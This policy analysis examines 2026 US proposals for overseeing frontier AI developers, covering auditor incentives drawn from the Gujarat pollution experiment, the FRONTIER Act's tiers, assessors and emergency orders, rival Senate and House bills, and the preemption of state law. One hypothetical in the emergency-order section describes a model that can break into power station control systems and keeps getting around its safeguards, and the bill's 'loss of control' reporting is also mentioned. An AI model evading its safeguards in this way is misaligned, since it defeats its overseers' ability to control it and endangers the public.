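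An AI body with only a few members could also find it hard to threaten one convincingly with expulsion. FINRA can expel a small broker with little effect on its own budget or the stock market. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its income, and barring one from the market would cut off millions of customers.

A FINRA for AI would also hold more dangerous secrets than FINRA does. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no FINRA examination has produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If officials classified its findings to protect them, outsiders would have more trouble telling whether the body was doing its job.

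FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but critics worry that some of these members also have conflicts of interest. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but not as a substitute for public oversight. FINRA seems to fit that role, since it works under a government regulator that can overrule it.

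### The White House plan

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to write a similar plan, under which an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's reprint of that report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but that President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was partly meant to calm companies that disliked the improvised restrictions of June.

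It did not settle who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would use or what the SEC would do. The administration was also divided about government review. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, blamed China's catching up partly on the push for government approval of models.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September relies instead on internal teams and outside auditors. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, published less than two weeks before the accord, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standards and audits in place of a regulator controlled by the White House. The accord provides for audits, but each company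 hires its own auditor.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies are the usual example, because the issuers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings that proved badly wrong in 2008. The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

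Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules included many safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

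Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules:

- The experimenters assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
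- An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

At factories under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

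Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries. But the experiment shows that certification and rotation may achieve little while the inspected company still picks and pays the inspector.

### How the lesson carries over to AI

Repeating a test is easier with AI than with pollution, because the second tester can use an exact copy of the model. But many of an evaluator's conclusions, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, are judgements on which two honest evaluators may disagree. If their pay depended on agreeing, they might learn to write similar reports.

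Random checks also work less well with few companies. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 factories a year. If it filed one false report for each, and each report had a 20 per cent chance of being checked, the team would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of escaping every check. At the same rate of checking, an AI evaluator that filed four false reports a year, two for each of two clients, would have a 41 per cent chance. An AI regulator should therefore check every report, which would be feasible with so few developers.

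Several AI proposals adopt parts of the Gujarat package. ARI's plan comes closest. It would pay verifiers from a central fund and let the government choose some of them. *Certified Safe* includes the repeated tests, but uses them to check the developer's work rather than an auditor's. Anthropic's framework suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent, but each developer would still engage its own evaluator.

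The Council on Foreign Relations would use industry money to fund shared testing equipment rather than the people who define "safe". This protects the standard from industry influence, but does not by itself ensure that testers are honest.

Other schemes resemble Gujarat's old system. California's SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but lets the assessed company pay its auditor at market rates. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial stake in the developer. An auditor can obey both rules and still know that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The auditors under the White House accord will be in the same position, and the licensed verifiers in the House's FRONTIER Act could be too, depending on who selects and pays them.

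Random assignment would conflict with Hadfield and Clark's plan, which lets developers switch regulators freely. The government could keep some competition by assigning more clients to regulators whose past findings had held up when it checked them. Regulators would then compete on accuracy but have less reason to keep their fees low. That is a good trade for frontier AI, because even an expensive audit would cost very little compared with training the model.

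## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed private assessor and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors include the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

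Under the bill, as under the state laws, a developer would not need outside approval to release a model but would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release. The bill is still a hybrid proposal because, in an emergency, the Secretary could block a release or halt a model's training or internal use.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill as introduced in the US House of Representatives sorts developers into tiers by size. Each tier adds new duties to those of the tiers below it.

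| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model, reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over the past 36 months | Safety framework, registration, yearly audit, regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
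| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

Both figures include affiliates, and the revenue can come from any business, so Google would meet the revenue threshold from advertising alone. Franklin described the bill as focusing on a "handful of companies".

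A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A company with no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier, however much it had raised or spent. If it also kept its models in-house, it would not have to publish a transparency report or have a safety framework. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this by covering developers that meet either a revenue test or a spending test.

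A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the compute thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, which is another fault, because more efficient training could let dangerous models fall below 10^26 operations. The bill does count computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would bring in some models whose original training run fell below the threshold.

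### Registration, audits and assessors

A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement's contents are much the same as in New York and Illinois, and the bill likewise gives no safety grounds for rejecting it. The fine for not having one is $10,000 a day, ten times the figure in those states but only about $3.7 million a year. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which a company of this size would take more seriously.

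The bill does more than state laws to address weak safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review those requirements every year. An auditor would check annually whether the developer had complied with its framework. The rules on auditors resemble those in Illinois. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial stake in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings.

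An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which the auditor does not do. Its reports, due at least every six months, would have to cover internal use as well as released models. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over it first. The company would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was adequate.

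The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the list of violations does not include running a model that the IVO considers too dangerous. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap through the licensing rules, which must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it would be safer for Congress to close it.

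The IVO has more to lose, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is close to the "vigilant" incentive that Bova and colleagues modelled. It gives the IVO a good reason to record every doubt, but it too works only if the government finds out what the IVO missed.

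People harmed by a model could sue its IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few small firms would assess a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection is probably necessary. But this limit would leave the licence as almost the only check on a careless IVO.

Assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence, very large developers would have a year to hire one. The first report could come six months after that, about two years after the bill became law. If no suitable IVO ever got a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin.

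### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would have to decide whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk has much the same meaning as in the state laws.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the feared attack would cost $2 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of such an attack is below 1 per cent. One assessor puts the chance at 0.3 per cent, an expected loss of $6 billion, and approves the model. Another puts it at 3 per cent, an expected loss of $60 billion, and rejects it. There is no record of similar attacks to show which assessor is right. The benefit figure would also be a guess, based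 mostly on information from the developer.

The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug. But a clinical trial measures both in the same patients, and a patient who doesn't accept the risks can refuse the drug. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the AI model that made it possible.

The bill's definitions also favor benefits over risks in the comparison. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find without an AI model, so the assessor counts only the risk that AI adds. The bill makes no similar deduction from the benefits. The assessor could credit the new model with the full $20 billion even if last year's model could do nearly all the same work.

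A model could pass this test even if its developer skipped cheap precautions. In the example, the first assessor accepts an expected loss of $6 billion even if a $10 million filter would halve it. *Certified Safe* would require developers to reduce such risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which would mean installing the filter. The bill also judges each model separately, so ten models that each carried an independent 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe could all pass, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 5 per cent.

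Some weighing is unavoidable, since a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model. Congress could keep the comparison as a minimum and also require reasonable precautions beyond it.

### An emergency order, day by day

If an IVO decides that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can act against a frontier developer in any tier, with or without a referral.

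Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's newest model, which employees are already using, can break into the control systems of power stations and keeps getting around its safeguards. If everyone except the Secretary took as long as the law allows, events might run as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO determines that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary |
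| 4 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 14 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| 44 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 46 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can go to court |
| 136 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The Secretary can issue the provisional order on a preliminary determination alone. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time. Without a final order, the provisional order would lapse 45 days after service, on day 49. It can lapse sooner if the developer asks for an early hearing, because the order ends seven days after the Secretary's decision. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

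The Secretary must support the final order with a written finding that gives facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

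At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, decides whether the evidence is adequate. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. In this example, the developer would lose the use of its model for six weeks before it could ask a judge to review the evidence.

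The federal district court in Washington would then have exclusive jurisdiction and 10 days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard usually defer to an agency's technical judgement.

The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days in June. Under this bill, a provisional order could last just as long without court review, and the Secretary would not have to publish it, because only final orders must be published. In other ways, Anthropic would have been better off under the bill. It would have received a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and, if one existed, a way to fix the problem. Committees of Congress would have received a copy of the order within three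 days. The order could also have been limited to certain users or functions, which might have spared most customers. ARI's emergency orders would protect developers better, since they would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

The bill's effect depends heavily on how courts read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off. A model that could teach an amateur to make a pathogen would then pose an imminent catastrophic risk as soon as it existed. Developers would argue for the narrower meaning that the word appears to have in Anthropic's draft bill, so Congress should specify which meaning it intends.

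An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, so it would not bind people with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### The only lawful route to a restriction

Under the bill, these orders would be the only way anyone in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a developer's use or release of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on any other law unless it expressly referred to this section. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

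The clause responds directly to the improvised controls of June, but it has a loophole. It applies only when an imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. The Commerce Department could say instead that it wanted to keep a model from foreign intelligence services, and argue that its export powers still applied. Officials would then face fewer procedural limits when responding to a smaller danger than to a larger one.

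The clause also does little about informal pressure. It covers "any action" that has the effect of limiting a model's release, which might include a request like the one OpenAI received before launching GPT-5.6. But the remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which has no effect on a request that a company could already legally refuse. OpenAI would have had a right to sue, but a company that agreed to a request out of fear of the government would be unlikely to do so.

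### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. LawAI, a legal research institute, called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it. LawAI wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

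The July bill is stricter than the draft in one respect and looser in another. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an IVO. The summary lists no emergency orders among the draft's provisions. The July bill includes emergency orders but requires only much larger companies to hire an IVO.

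The July bill dropped other useful parts of the draft, including its whistleblower protections and the $100 million a year it authorised for CAISI. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs and could have paid its technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill gives the licensing work to the Under Secretary with no authorised budget or special hiring powers, and its fees only cover the cost of registration. A separate bill from Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorise money for it. The House Science Committee advanced that bill in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but on its own it would not staff the Under Secretary's office.

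The Hugging Face break-in became public just before the July bill appeared, and it changed what some members wanted. On the day Obernolte introduced his bill, Baeza Garcia (2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*) reported on another that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add model containment language to the FRONTIER Act and asked for a September committee vote, according to Kelley (2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

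The existing text has better rules for reporting such an incident than the companies' proposals do. It requires a report within 72 hours of any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if the model has not been released and no one has been hurt. But it lacks a specific duty to keep a model contained.

### The Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act

By September, three senators were negotiating their own bill: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the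 company could challenge the decision in federal court.

A duty of care could fill the largest gap in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer that ignored its assessor's warnings might then be breaking the law even if no disaster was imminent. The power to block a release might also be wider than the House bill's emergency orders, but the negotiators had not agreed how wide, and no text was public. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test their models. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

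On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, she reported a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still considered it the most likely route to a law in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

House members released two more texts on 19 November. Trahan published revisions to the July bill, which suggests that even a cosponsor did not regard it as finished. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For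 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer? | A licensed IVO | A yearly auditor, plus an IVO for the largest developers | Still in dispute | An outside reviewer |
| Can the government stop a model? | No such power listed | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes, if it judges the model unsafe | Yes, if the danger is serious and immediate |
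| What happens to state law? | Three-year override of laws aimed at model development | Permanent override on three subjects | Override, with details unsettled | States may go further |

Maloy said that developers should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That could mean a check before release, but the sponsors' announcement doesn't describe an approval requirement. The proposal's emergency power sounds much like the one in Obernolte's, so the clearest difference between the two House proposals is how they treat the states.

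### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary, the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

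States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. A state attorney general could also choose to receive federal incident and assessment reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. This would allow some enforcement even if a future federal administration preferred not to sue.

The override would also bar states from requiring outside approval before a model's release if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk, and Congress would not be creating such a requirement itself. A state could apparently still require developers to be able to shut down their models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have, because that is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. But the state could not require an outsider to check that the shutdown worked.

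Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national framework when they released their draft, and the July bill's sponsors want to avoid different rules in each state. The argument is reasonable, since a model is the same product in every state. It would be stronger if the existing state laws conflicted more. A developer that meets New York's incident-reporting deadline, for example, will also meet California's.

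Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy also wants to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. In September, ARI and its allies urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act lends their position some support, because its registration and audit rules closely resemble provisions that states adopted first. CSIS found that only the more modest state experiments had become law, which suggests that states are less likely to impose extreme rules on developers than supporters of preemption fear.

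The July bill goes beyond the state laws by adding minimum standards for frameworks, assessors for the largest companies and the power to suspend a model. These additions justify some preemption of state law. The bill's override is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years. Congress would therefore have less reason to return to the subject if the federal rules proved weak.

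The override could also leave a gap in enforcement. It has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the federal incident reporting system could take six months to open. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce their own rules. The word "new" in the clause may exempt existing state laws from the override, although the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Congress could avoid the gap by overriding each state duty only when its federal equivalent takes effect.

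### Prospects after the midterms

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then, including H.R. 9925, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Beyer said on 19 November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking advice on their text and working with the relevant committees, so the sponsors seem to be preparing the bill for the next Congress rather than trying to pass it in December.

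The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections should give them more influence over the next version. That probably helps those who want to preserve state powers, but Democrats are not united on this, since Trahan put her name to both House texts that would override state laws. Any bill will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. An emergency power seems the most likely part to survive, because the July bill and the SAFE AI outline both contain one and the Senate negotiators were discussing something stronger. A requirement for approval before every release is much further from becoming law, as none of the House proposals clearly includes one.
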